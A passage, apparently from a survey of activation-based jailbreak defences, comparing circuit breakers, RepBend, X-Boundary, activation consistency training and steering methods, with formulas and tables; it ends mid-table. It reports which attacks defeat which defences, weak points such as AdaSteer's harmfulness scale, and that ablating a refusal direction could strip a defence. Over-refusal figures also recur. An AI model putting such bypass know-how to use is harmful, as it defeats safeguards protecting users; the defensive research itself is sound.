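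To count these refusals, the researchers searched for stock phrases and also checked the rerouted models' answers for high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a piece of text is. They added the second check because a tripped circuit breaker produces gibberish without the stock phrases of an ordinary refusal. Tripping the breaker with a harmless request may confuse a user more than a refusal would, because nothing in the answer explains what went wrong. Zou and colleagues suggest using a probe to detect when a breaker has tripped and replace the output with a proper message. They also test such probes as a separate defence.

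WildChat consists mostly of everyday requests, and rerouting can reduce compliance much more on harmless requests that resemble attacks. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, tested the models that Zou and colleagues had released on harmless prompts from WildJailbreak that look harmful in form. The original Llama-3-8B complied with 92.0% of them and the rerouted version with only 52.4%. For Mistral, compliance fell from 100% to 82.0%. Compliance did not fall for either model on XSTest, but XSTest was in their training data.

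Much of this over-refusal seems to come from the choice of training data. When Yousefpour and colleagues trained their own circuit-breaker version of Llama on different data, it complied with 89.2% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Its average attack success rate was 8.6%, close to the public model's 8.0%. However, their training data included other WildJailbreak prompts, which gave the new model an advantage on the compliance test.

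### Changing the loss

Rerouting moves harmful activations away from their original positions, but it does not specify where they should go or directly separate them from harmless ones. Two methods from 2025 try to address these limitations.

Yousefpour and colleagues call their version RepBend. If $v$ is the difference between the new and the original activation on the same text, RepBend minimises

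$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v_{\text{safe}}\rVert_2 \;-\; \alpha\lVert v_{\text{unsafe}}\rVert_2 \;-\; \beta\,\bar{c} \;+\; \gamma\,D_{\text{KL}}$$

The first two terms keep activations on safe text close to their original values and push activations on unsafe text as far from theirs as possible. The quantity $\bar c$ is the average cosine similarity between the new activations on different unsafe requests. Raising it makes the model more likely to respond to all such requests in the same way, and so to refuse consistently instead of producing random text. The last term keeps the model's output probabilities on safe text close to the original ones.

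On Llama-3-8B, eight attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time on average against RepBend and 8.0% against the public circuit-breaker model. RepBend complied with 89.2% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, as did the circuit-breaker model that Yousefpour and colleagues trained on the same data. The new loss therefore made Llama more robust without increasing over-refusal on those prompts.

Published results differ on how much RepBend reduces a model's general ability. Yousefpour and colleagues report that Llama's average over eight tests fell only from 67.1 to 65.9. But Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (*Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, 2025) tested the public RepBend model and found that its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had dropped from 75% to 49%. GSM8K is one of the eight tests in the RepBend average, and that drop alone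 would lower the average by more than 3 points. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the tests differed in some important detail. Simko and colleagues found no such loss in the circuit-breaker model, which scored 75.4%.

One possible cause is the second term in RepBend's loss, which rewards distance without limit, whereas the rerouting loss reaches zero once the activations are perpendicular. Simko and colleagues point out that training can therefore diverge unless the developer stops it at the right moment. Yousefpour and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sometimes sensitive to its settings.

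#### Comparing distances

Simko and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing distances with one another. Let $\bar h'$ be the average of the new harmful activations in a batch, $d$ a measure of distance and $m$ a margin. For a harmful example the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ d(h'_{\text{harmful}},\,\bar h') - d(h'_{\text{harmful}},\,h_{\text{harmful}}) + m\big)$$

This loss reaches zero once the new activation is closer to the other harmful activations than to its original position by at least the margin. A matching loss for harmless examples keeps each activation closer to its original position than to the harmful average. The circuit-breaker loss is a special case without the terms that gather harmful activations together and separate them from harmless ones. Simko and colleagues also trained a version with adversarial training, in which a small network searches for harmful activations that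 are hard to tell from harmless ones.

On Llama-3-8B, GCG had a success rate of 2.9% against circuit breakers and zero against the new loss. A stronger variant of GCG had rates of 13.8% and zero. Each test covered only 80 requests. The new method also moved harmful activations more consistently when the researchers changed the format of the text or translated it into five other languages. The version with adversarial training took up to 12 hours on an H200, while rerouting took 20 minutes on an A100, an older and slower processor.

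When Simko and colleagues attacked circuit breakers through the input embeddings, the measured success rate depended heavily on the judge. They scored the most harmful of six attempts at each of 41 requests, and the attack success rate was 90.2% with the HarmBench classifier but 29.3% with StrongREJECT. They think the HarmBench classifier often classifies an answer by its opening words, even if the rest is nonsense. That would inflate the success rate against circuit breakers in particular, because models with this defence often begin to comply and then become incoherent. It probably does not explain the 100% success rate that Schwinn and Geisler measured with the same classifier, since they checked a sample by hand and found only one false positive.

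With the new loss and adversarial training, the StrongREJECT figure dropped to 4.9%. General ability stayed close to the original model's, but Simko and colleagues did not report testing for over-refusal. They warn that their models may produce incoherent text when they misclassify a harmless request as harmful.

### Conversations with several turns

Zou and colleagues designed and tested circuit breakers for single requests, and the defence works poorly in longer conversations. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Crescendo, a multi-turn attack that needs only prompts, succeeded in 54.2% of attempts against the public circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B, with at most ten turns per attempt. This was only slightly below the original model's rate.

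To find out why multi-turn attacks succeed against a rerouted model, researchers trained a classifier to tell harmful from harmless text by the model's activations. It was 99.9% accurate on new single-turn examples. They then gave the model the final answers from five successful attacks, with varying amounts of the preceding conversation. The more of the conversation they included, the fewer of the answer's tokens the classifier marked as harmful, even though the answer stayed the same. The activations for the harmful text had moved into a region that rerouting is supposed to leave unchanged. This contradicts the assumption that the activations for a harmful answer do not depend on how the attacker obtained it.

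An obvious remedy is to add harmful conversations to the circuit-breaker set. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, did this and found that it worked, but at a high price in needless refusals. They then developed two measures to bring the refusals down. One adds borderline harmless examples to the retain set, such as a question about the harmful effects of a drug, together with helpful answers. The other is an extra loss that pushes refusals and borderline harmless answers apart:

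$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h'(x_{\text{refusal}}),\,h(x_{\text{borderline}}))\big)$$

The formula uses refusals instead of harmful answers because the rest of the training tends to move activations for harmful text towards those for refusals. Keeping borderline answers away from refusals therefore also keeps them away from the rerouted harmful text.

The next table shows, in percentages, how each addition affects Qwen2.5-7B. ActorAttack is another multi-turn attack, and PHTest is a set of software-generated harmless prompts that look harmful.

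| Training | ActorAttack success | XSTest refusals | OR-Bench refusals | PHTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| Rerouting with single requests | 63.0 | 9.2 | 6.7 | 14.7 |
| Harmful conversations added | 15.5 | 20.4 | 34.0 | 43.7 |
| Borderline examples added | 15.5 | 18.0 | 6.3 | 25.0 |
| Separation loss added | 17.5 | 10.4 | 5.3 | 15.0 |

The harmful conversations provided most of the protection against ActorAttack and caused most of the over-refusal. Against Crescendo and a third multi-turn attack, RedQueen, rerouting with single requests had already achieved more than half of the total reduction in attack success. The borderline examples solved the over-refusal problem on OR-Bench, but they came from a larger version of the same collection, which makes it the easiest of the three tests to improve on. They helped less on PHTest and hardly at all on the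 hand-written XSTest. Adding the separation loss reduced over-refusal on both, but also reduced protection by 2 points. Adding many more borderline examples was a poor substitute because it sharply increased the success of multi-turn attacks.

Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison on four models. The table averages their results over three multi-turn attacks (ActorAttack, RedQueen and Crescendo) and four sets of harmless prompts. Their circuit-breaker models had also been trained on harmful conversations.

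| Model and training | Multi-turn success (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** | 39.2 | 9.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 9.0 | 34.8 |
| X-Boundary | 9.2 | 14.8 |
| **Mistral-7B** | 53.2 | 12.1 |
| Circuit breakers | 12.8 | 45.6 |
| X-Boundary | 14.5 | 19.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 59.2 | 8.2 |
| Circuit breakers | 11.0 | 31.1 |
| X-Boundary | 13.7 | 11.9 |
| **Qwen2.5-14B** | 57.0 | 4.8 |
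| Circuit breakers | 12.0 | 47.8 |
| X-Boundary | 14.0 | 7.8 |

X-Boundary kept most of the protection and removed most of the extra refusals on every model. On PHTest, which is a fairer test than OR-Bench, Llama still refused 28.7% of harmless prompts, about twice the original model's 13.7%. Like circuit breakers, ordinary refusal training on harmful conversations caused heavy over-refusal. It gave Llama an average over-refusal rate of 37.2%, with about the same protection. None of the three attacks was an adaptive attack on X-Boundary.

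Circuit breakers did much worse on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Lu and colleagues tested two small ones from early 2025, distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On the version based on Llama-8B, circuit breakers reduced compliance with plain HarmBench requests only from 55.4% to 52.8%, while X-Boundary cut it to 13.3%. They suggest that reasoning models may represent harmful text differently, and that X-Boundary's separation loss makes training easier. Supporting the second explanation, two ordinary models reached a set level of training loss 18% and 26% sooner with X-Boundary. If slow training is the cause, circuit breakers might also work on reasoning models if trained for longer.

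## Activation consistency training

Activation consistency training (ACT) trains a model to produce the same activations for a harmful request wrapped in a jailbreak as for the plain request, at the point where the model is about to answer. If the model refuses the plain request, it should then refuse the wrapped one too. The model's own activations on the plain request serve as the training target, so nobody has to write refusals. Circuit breakers, by contrast, push harmful activations away from their original positions without a specific target. ACT also differs from LAT in that the developer supplies known jailbreaks, so training does not have to search for damaging perturbations.

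### The loss and the tokens it matches

Each training example pairs a plain request $x$ with a jailbroken version $A(x)$. A frozen copy of the original model reads $x$, and the model being trained reads $A(x)$. If $h_0$ is the frozen model's activation and $h_\theta$ the trained model's, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,A(x))} \sum_{l} \sum_{t \in T} \big\lVert h_{\theta,t}^{(l)}(A(x)) - h_{0,t}^{(l)}(x) \big\rVert_2^2$$

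where $l$ runs over every layer and $T$ is the set of tokens that the two prompts share at the end.

Using a frozen model to produce the target activations keeps them fixed throughout training. If they came from the model being trained, they would change with every update, and the original refusal could gradually weaken. The developer can also compute the target activations once and store them, so each training step takes one forward and one backward pass on the jailbroken prompt.

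When a jailbreak rewrites the whole request, the two prompts share only about six tokens. These are the chat template tokens that close the user's turn, open the model's turn and, in a reasoning model, begin the chain of thought. They come after the request, where Zhao and colleagues found that refusal largely forms.

ACT requires more than restoring the activation's projection onto the refusal direction. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a plain harmful request sat at (5, 5) and one jailbreak moved it to (6, −2), a shift partly perpendicular to the refusal direction. Restoration raises the projection from 2 back to 7 but leaves the activation at (9, 2), a distance of 5 from the plain request. The ACT loss reaches zero only at (5, 5).

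### The 2025 experiments

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. To check whether matching activations could help, they first copied activations from a plain prompt into the model's run on a wrapped one. They tested this on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. Gemma 2 2B avoided the user's wrong answer 49% of the time without copying, 65% with activations copied at one layer, and 86% at every layer. ACT trains the model to produce these activations without copying. Training on every prompt token made the models behave erratically, so the researchers used only the tokens at the end that both prompts share.

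The jailbreak training sets had 830 to 1,330 examples per model, all based on HarmBench requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered inside a jailbreak. This filter matters because ACT copies whatever the model already does with the plain request, so if the model answers a harmful request when asked directly, ACT would teach it to answer the jailbroken version too. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven consistency methods, including ACT, on 108 models deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored) but increased sycophancy.

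Irpan and colleagues compared ACT with bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), an older method that trains the model to respond to the jailbroken prompt with the answer it gave to the plain one. The table shows attack success on two sets of harmful requests, ClearHarm and WildguardTest, and the share of harmless but risky-looking requests that each model answered.

| Model and training | ClearHarm success (%) | WildguardTest success (%) | XSTest answered (%) | WildJailbreak answered (%) |
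|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2 27B** | 71.3 | 44.4 | 74.4 | 93.3 |
| ACT | 13.5 | 24.6 | 75.6 | 95.2 |
| BCT | 3.5 | 17.4 | 72.1 | 90.5 |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | 76.4 | 55.5 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
| ACT | 56.3 | 38.7 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| BCT | 11.0 | 18.4 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |

BCT stopped far more jailbreaks than ACT but caused more over-refusal. Irpan and colleagues report that ACT had almost no effect on responses to harmless requests. That fits the Gemma models, but on Gemini the share of XSTest prompts answered fell by 8 percentage points. This is only about seven of the 86 prompts, so it could be chance. Irpan and colleagues suggest that models trained with ACT learn to be cautious about classing prompts as unsafe, so they miss many jailbreaks but rarely mistake a harmless request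 for one.

### Results on reasoning models

The 2025 tests on Gemini were run with its reasoning mode off. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, applied ACT and BCT to five models that reason before they answer. The small training set had about 100 HarmBench requests per model, each paired with a PAIR-style rewrite, and 100 ordinary instructions. On the ordinary instructions, the frozen and trained models read the same prompt, and the loss penalises any difference between their activations. This discourages training from changing how the model processes harmless requests.

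The researchers tested each model on fixed jailbreaks for requests outside the training set, and then against an adaptive attacker. The attacker was a language model with 7 billion parameters, trained separately against each version of each target. It needed only to send prompts and read replies. It was trained on 15 requests, using about 1,800 attempts, and then had 40 attempts at each test request. A request counted as broken if StrongREJECT rated any attempt as successful. The adaptive figures below combine the attacker's 15 training requests with 85 new ones.

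| Model | Fixed jailbreaks: undefended (%) | ACT (%) | BCT (%) | Adaptive attacker: undefended (%) | ACT (%) | BCT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 94 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 0.0 | 18.4 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2 | 2.4 | 51.0 | 100 | 14 | 36 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5 | 11.2 | 14.3 | 88 | 33 | 57 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 97 | 0 | 15.3 |

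The attacker succeeded on nearly every request against the undefended models, so a weak attack does not explain ACT's low attack success rates. BCT did slightly better than ACT against fixed jailbreaks on GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4, but it never did better against the adaptive attacker.

This reverses the 2025 ranking. Shah and colleagues point out that BCT has to imitate an entire chain of thought, whereas ACT acts before the reasoning begins. That may explain the reversal, but their comparison also favoured ACT, because they tuned its adapters for each model and used a single recipe for BCT. The adaptive attacker started from PAIR-style examples, which resemble the rewrites in the training data, so the results are weak evidence about optimised suffixes or long conversations. The study did not test attackers with access to the weights. The same method was less effective against prompt injection,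 in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model is processing. An adaptive attacker succeeded on 37% of the prompt-injection examples with GPT-OSS-20B and on nearly all with Gemma.

Another comparison does little to settle how well ACT works. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) list identical jailbreak results for ACT and BCT, but state elsewhere that they did not test ACT on jailbreaks. A related method they did test, which matches the model's attention patterns, roughly halved attack success on ClearHarm for two Gemma 3 models but raised it from 6% to 27% on Qwen3-4B, which had refused almost everything before training.

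#### Replacing the chain of thought

Shah and colleagues tested whether the defence depends on safe reasoning. They took the compliant reasoning that undefended models had produced when jailbroken, copied it into the defended models, and had those models write only the final answer. Models trained with ACT refused at least 98% of the time, while most of those trained with BCT often followed the copied reasoning and complied. In a harder version of the test on Qwen3-8B, they also supplied the first sentence of the harmful answer, and the ACT model still refused all 82 prompts.

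Gautam and colleagues found that ACT could not defend against prefilled answers, but they had tried to train it on the prefills themselves. A prefill comes after the prompt, so it does not change the prompt's activations and leaves no difference for the loss to reduce. Shah and colleagues trained on jailbroken prompts, where the activations do differ. ACT may therefore protect against a prefill that accompanies a kind of jailbreak used in training. Nobody has yet shown that it also protects against a prefill attached to a plain request.

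#### Harmless requests and general ability

Shah and colleagues did not measure over-refusal in the models they had trained against jailbreaks. Their only check on side effects was MMLU.

| Model | Undefended (%) | ACT (%) | BCT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83.1 | 75.2 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.3 | 75.0 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9 | 57.4 | 58.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 69.6 | 66.9 | 69.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 75.9 | 70.1 | 73.5 |

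ACT lowered scores by 2.7 to 7.9 points, more than BCT did on every model. The study counted an answer as wrong if the model ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning, so some of the drop could come from unfinished reasoning instead of lost knowledge. The study did not include harder tests of mathematics or programming, where damage to a long chain of thought would be easier to see.

### Does the training work through a refusal direction?

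Shah and colleagues also asked what ACT changes inside the model. For each layer, they averaged the difference between the trained and original models' activations on the same training jailbreaks, at the shared tokens, and scaled the result to length one:

$$d^{(l)} = \frac{\bar\delta^{(l)}}{\lVert \bar\delta^{(l)} \rVert_2}, \qquad \bar\delta^{(l)} = \mathbb{E}\big[h_{\theta}^{(l)}(A(x)) - h_{0}^{(l)}(A(x))\big]$$

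Shah and colleagues call $d$ a refusal direction, but it differs from the harmful-minus-harmless direction $r$ that the other defences use. If training worked perfectly, $h_\theta(A(x))$ would equal $h_0(x)$, and $\bar\delta$ would be the average of $h_0(x) - h_0(A(x))$, which is the reverse of the jailbreak shift $s$ that Yu and colleagues measured. Their jailbreaks moved activations partly against $r$, so $d$ should point partly along $r$. It should also reflect whatever else the jailbreaks changed on average, such as traces of a fictional setting. Shah and colleagues do not report how closely $d$ and $r$ align.

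The researchers then steered the models with $d$ at later layers. They added $d$ to the original model on jailbreaks to test whether the direction could produce refusals, and subtracted it from the trained model to test whether the defence depended on it. They also added it to the original model on harmless prompts to measure needless refusals. They counted refusals by their opening words and read a sample of the other answers. The steering strengths in the table were set separately for each model and are not comparable between models.

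| Model | Strength | Original plus $d$: jailbreaks refused (%) | Trained minus $d$: jailbreaks refused (%) | Original plus $d$: harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 61.2 | 58.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 100.0 | 1.2 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 6.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 56.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 10 | 72.4 | 5.1 | 35.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 10 | 33.7 | 98.0 | 5.1 |
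| GPT-OSS-20B | 400 | 53.2 | unusable | unusable |

Qwen3-8B gave the clearest result. At strength 10, subtracting $d$ from the trained model and adding it to the original almost swapped their behaviour, and the trained model's compliant answers contained real harmful content. Qwen3-1.7B behaved similarly at strength 20, but the original model also refused more than half of the harmless prompts. At strength 10, subtracting $d$ removed the smaller model's defence, but adding it to the original model produced hardly any refusals. The smaller model's defence seems to depend on $d$, but adding $d$ at the same strength is not enough to recreate it.

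On Gemma, adding $d$ to the original model raised refusals of jailbreaks from 7% to about 34%, less than a third of the gain from training. Greater strengths produced empty replies and eventually broke the model. Subtracting $d$ from the trained model left its refusal rate essentially unchanged at 98%. The vector that Shah and colleagues found therefore cannot account for most of Gemma's gain. A vector taken from different tokens or layers might work better, so this does not prove that Gemma has no such direction.

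The other two models gave only partial results. Many of Phi-4's replies were empty when the researchers subtracted $d$ or added it on harmless prompts. Empty replies do not count as refusals, so the 5.1% is hard to interpret. GPT-OSS-20B refused about half of the jailbreaks with $d$ added, but its outputs in the other two experiments were too degraded to use.

Even the Qwen results do not show that restoring the refusal direction explains the whole gain. Arditi and colleagues had already made ordinary chat models refuse or comply by adding or removing $r$. Any vector with a large enough component along $r$ might do the same, so the swap shows that $d$ can control refusal, but not that it contains everything the model learned in training. Steering also adds the same vector for every prompt, whereas the effect of the trained weights can vary between prompts. This variation probably matters,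 since Chang and colleagues could make one model's weaknesses resemble another's only when they set the value along the refusal direction separately for each prompt.

Gautam and colleagues found related evidence of a concentrated effect in Gemma-3-4B, though for sycophancy rather than jailbreaks. Copying one middle-layer activation from a trained model into the original recovered 78% of the improvement on questions where only the trained model had resisted the user's wrong answer. But they copied all of the activation's thousands of dimensions, so the result does not show that the defence depends on a single direction.

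ACT most likely restores a refusal signal on jailbroken prompts and also changes other things, in proportions that vary by model. A more direct test would take the original model, reset only the component along $r$ to its value on the plain request, and compare the resulting refusals with the trained model's. Ablating $r$ from the trained model would show whether the defence still depends on the original signal. If it does, anyone who can download the weights could probably remove the defence the same way.

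## Steering a model back towards refusal during generation

Activation consistency training changes a model's weights to correct its activations on jailbroken prompts. Steering aims for a similar correction but leaves the weights unchanged, so a developer can add it to a finished model without retraining. Extra code adds a vector to the activations each time the model runs, and usually keeps adding it while the model writes its answer. The main difficulty is steering jailbreaks towards refusal without doing the same to harmless requests, and methods differ mainly in how they set the vector for each input.

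### Adding the same vector to every input

The simplest method adds a fixed multiple of the refusal direction to every activation at the chosen layers:

$$h' = h + \lambda r$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength. Unlike restoration, this method adds the same amount however strong the refusal component already is.

Adding a fixed vector to restore refusal can also push harmless requests towards refusal. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a jailbreak had moved a harmful request from (5, 5) to (2, 1), and adding (3, 4) moves it back. But the same addition would move a harmless request at (3, −1) to (6, 3). Its projection onto the refusal direction would rise from 1 to 6, close to the value of 7 for a harmful request without a jailbreak.

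In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured this problem by using a constant vector as a baseline for their own method. They built seven kinds of jailbreak from 100 AdvBench requests, including GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and requests written in cipher, and GPT-4o judged whether the model resisted each one. The table shows each model's results before and after they added the vector. MATH, like GSM8K, is a set of mathematics problems.

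| Model | Attacks blocked (%) | XSTest compliance (%) | MATH (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 → 100 | 92.4 → 4.0 | 45 → 37 | 81 → 65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 → 100 | 97.2 → 71.6 | 67 → 2 | 96 → 1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7 → 99.4 | 82.0 → 6.0 | 44 → 0 | 79 → 0 |

The steering vector blocked almost every attack, but it also made Llama and Gemma refuse nearly all the harmless XSTest prompts. Qwen still answered most of those prompts but solved almost none of the mathematics problems, so the vector probably damaged its answers as well as making it refuse. The table covers only one setting per model. Weaker steering would do less harm but presumably block fewer attacks.

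Earlier researchers had tried two ways to avoid this. Surgical, a method from 2024, removes the part of the refusal vector associated with needless refusals, but still adds the result to every input. In tests by Sheng and colleagues, it blocked 82.8% of attacks on Llama, but XSTest compliance fell to 62.0%. CAST (conditional activation steering) adds the vector only when an input's activations resemble those of known harmful prompts. It kept XSTest compliance within 6 points of the original on all three models but scored zero on both mathematics tests, apparently because its rule classified the problems as harmful requests.

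### AdaSteer: a different strength for each input

CAST's steering is either on or off. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates a steering strength for each input from where its activation lies along two directions. Like *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, which is by a different group, it treats harmfulness and refusal as separate signals.

The first is the rejection direction, $d_R$. It is the average activation on harmful requests that the model refused, minus the average on harmful requests that it answered. Since both groups of requests are harmful, the difference should mostly reflect the decision to refuse. The second is the harmfulness direction, $d_H$. Despite its name, it points from harmful requests that the model answered towards harmless requests that it answered.

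Both scales start at $\mu$, the average activation on harmful requests that the model answered. An input's positions on the two scales are

$$p_R = (h - \mu)\cdot d_R, \qquad p_H = (h - \mu)\cdot d_H$$

and each position determines a steering strength:

$$\lambda_R = w_R\,p_R + b_R, \qquad \lambda_H = w_H\,p_H + b_H$$

To fit the first line, Zhao and colleagues measured how strongly they had to steer the model before it refused harmful requests it had previously answered. Inputs further back along the rejection direction needed stronger steering. For the second line, they measured how strongly they had to steer the model towards compliance on harmless OR-Bench requests it had wrongly refused. They call the fit logistic regression, although the formulas are straight lines. They then adjusted the values with a small search, using some jailbreak prompts that do not appear in the final tests.

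At every layer and token, the method applies both pushes:

$$h' = h + \lambda_R v_R + \lambda_H v_H$$

The rejection vector $v_R$ is $d_R$, and $v_H$ pushes the model towards compliance. The average values for Llama-3.1-8B, taken over inputs that the undefended model answered, show why one scale is not enough.

| Prompts | $p_R$ | $\lambda_R$ (towards refusal) | $p_H$ | $\lambda_H$ (towards compliance) |
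|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | −74.8 | 0.22 | −17.4 | 0.03 |
| GCG | −26.4 | 0.08 | −17.0 | 0.01 |
| XSTest | −40.7 | 0.08 | 18.4 | 0.32 |
| AlpacaEval (ordinary requests) | −51.0 | 0.09 | 6.0 | 0.22 |

Ordinary requests lie further from refusal on the rejection scale than GCG attacks do, and the two get almost the same push towards refusal. They differ on the harmfulness scale, where ordinary requests also get a substantial push towards compliance and GCG attacks get almost none.

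The method measures an input along two directions, $d_H$ and $d_R$, but may steer it only along $d_R$. In the printed formula, $v_H$ is the part of $d_H$ that lies along $d_R$, so it can only strengthen or cancel the push from $v_R$. This reading fits an ablation study in which Zhao and colleagues replaced $v_H$ with the reversed rejection vector. The method still blocked 92.1% of attacks on Llama, and compliance with harmless requests fell by less than three points.

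#### Results on attacks and over-refusal

The seven attacks included AutoDAN, GCG, ciphers and translation into other languages. The compliance column averages results on XSTest and OKTest, two sets of harmless requests that look risky. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares the steered model's answers to ordinary requests with the original model's, and 50% means the judge found them equally good.

| Model | Attacks blocked (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
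|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1 → 91.9 | 94.4 → 97.9 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 → 91.7 | 95.0 → 91.1 | 48.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.3 → 85.9 | 86.3 → 92.8 | 48.3 |

AdaSteer reduced over-refusal on Llama and Gemma, which is unusual for a defence, because of its push towards compliance. Without that push, it blocked about as many attacks on Llama but answered only 74.4% of the harmless requests. Some weak results don't show in the averages. On Gemma, AdaSteer blocked 75% of cipher attacks and 86% of GCG attacks, while the undefended model blocked 90% of GCG attacks.

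None of the seven attacks was designed against AdaSteer. Its second scale is an obvious weak point, because AdaSteer steers the model towards complying with a harmful request that looks harmless on that scale. Persuasive rewordings would be a useful test because they sometimes lower a model's harmfulness signal, but none of the attacks relied on persuasion.

### AlphaSteer: a vector computed from the activation

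AlphaSteer replaces these separate measurements and strengths with a single matrix. Sheng and colleagues multiply the activation by a learned matrix $\Delta$, and the product is the steering vector:

$$h' = h + \lambda\,\Delta h$$

A constant vector is the same for every input, whereas $\Delta h$ varies with the activation. The aim is for $\Delta h$ to be zero when $h$ comes from a harmless request and equal to the refusal vector $r$ when it comes from a harmful one. If $H_b$ is a matrix whose columns are activations from harmless prompts, and $H_m$ is the same for harmful prompts, the two goals are

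$$\Delta H_b = 0, \qquad \Delta H_m = R$$

where every column of $R$ is a copy of $r$. Each activation comes from the last token of its prompt.

#### The null-space constraint

The first goal requires every row of $\Delta$ to be perpendicular to every harmless activation. The vectors that meet this condition form the null space of $H_b$ (strictly, its left null space). Sheng and colleagues build a matrix $P$ that keeps only the part of an activation lying in that space:

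1. Multiply $H_b$ by its own transpose. The result, $H_b H_b^{\top}$, has the same null space, but its size depends only on the width of the residual stream and not on the number of prompts.
2. Decompose it into perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much the harmless activations extend along it.
3. Collect the directions with an eigenvalue of zero as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$.
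4. Set $P = \hat U \hat U^{\top}$.

Setting $\Delta = \tilde\Delta P$ then satisfies the first goal for any $\tilde\Delta$, because $P$ maps each of the harmless activations to zero before $\tilde\Delta$ acts.

In practice, the method treats a chosen percentage of the smallest eigenvalues as zero. Harmless activations may have small components along the corresponding directions, so steering can still move them slightly. Raising the percentage enlarges the null space, which gives the method more ways to detect harmful activations but lets it disturb harmless ones more.

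#### Rebuilding the refusal vector

The second goal determines $\tilde\Delta$. The method uses regularised least squares, which looks for a matrix that turns the harmful activations into copies of $r$ without having very large entries:

$$\tilde\Delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\tilde\Delta}\ \lVert \tilde\Delta P H_m - R \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert \tilde\Delta P \rVert^2$$

The penalty, weighted by $\alpha$, stops the matrix from fitting the training prompts too closely. The problem has an exact solution, so it needs no gradient descent:

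$$\tilde\Delta^{*} = R H_m^{\top} P^{\top}\big(P H_m H_m^{\top} P^{\top} + \alpha P P^{\top}\big)^{+}$$

The symbol $^{+}$ stands for the pseudoinverse, a version of the inverse that also exists for matrices that have none.

#### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that all harmless activations lie along the line through the origin and (3, −1). The null space is the perpendicular line through (1, 3), and

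$$P = \frac{1}{10}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 3 & 9 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let the training data contain one harmful activation, the jailbreak at (2, 1), and let the refusal vector be (3, 4). Ignoring the penalty, the regression gives

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 1.8 \\ 0.8 & 2.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the jailbreak, the first entry of $\Delta h$ is 0.6 × 2 + 1.8 × 1 = 3 and the second is 0.8 × 2 + 2.4 × 1 = 4, so $\Delta h$ equals the refusal vector. For the harmless request at (3, −1), both entries are zero. The table uses $\lambda = 1$ and adds two jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

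| Input | Activation | Steering vector | After steering | Projection onto refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | (3, −1) | (0, 0) | (3, −1) | 1 → 1 |
| Jailbreak used in training | (2, 1) | (3, 4) | (5, 5) | 2 → 7 |
| Second jailbreak | (4, −0.5) | (1.5, 2) | (5.5, 1.5) | 2 → 4.5 |
| Third jailbreak | (6, −2) | (0, 0) | (6, −2) | 2 → 2 |

All three jailbreaks suppress the refusal component by the same amount, but the second gets only half the correction and the third gets none, because it lies exactly on the harmless line. AlphaSteer's correction depends on the part of an activation that harmless prompts do not share, not on how far a jailbreak has lowered the refusal signal. A real activation has thousands of dimensions, so a jailbreak is unlikely to land entirely within the harmless region, but it could come close enough to weaken the correction.

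#### Robustness, over-refusal and capability

Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer on the same attacks and questions as the constant vector, and compared it with circuit breakers.

| Model and defence | Attacks blocked (%) | XSTest compliance (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | MATH (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 48.0 | 92.4 | 50.0 | 45 | 81 |
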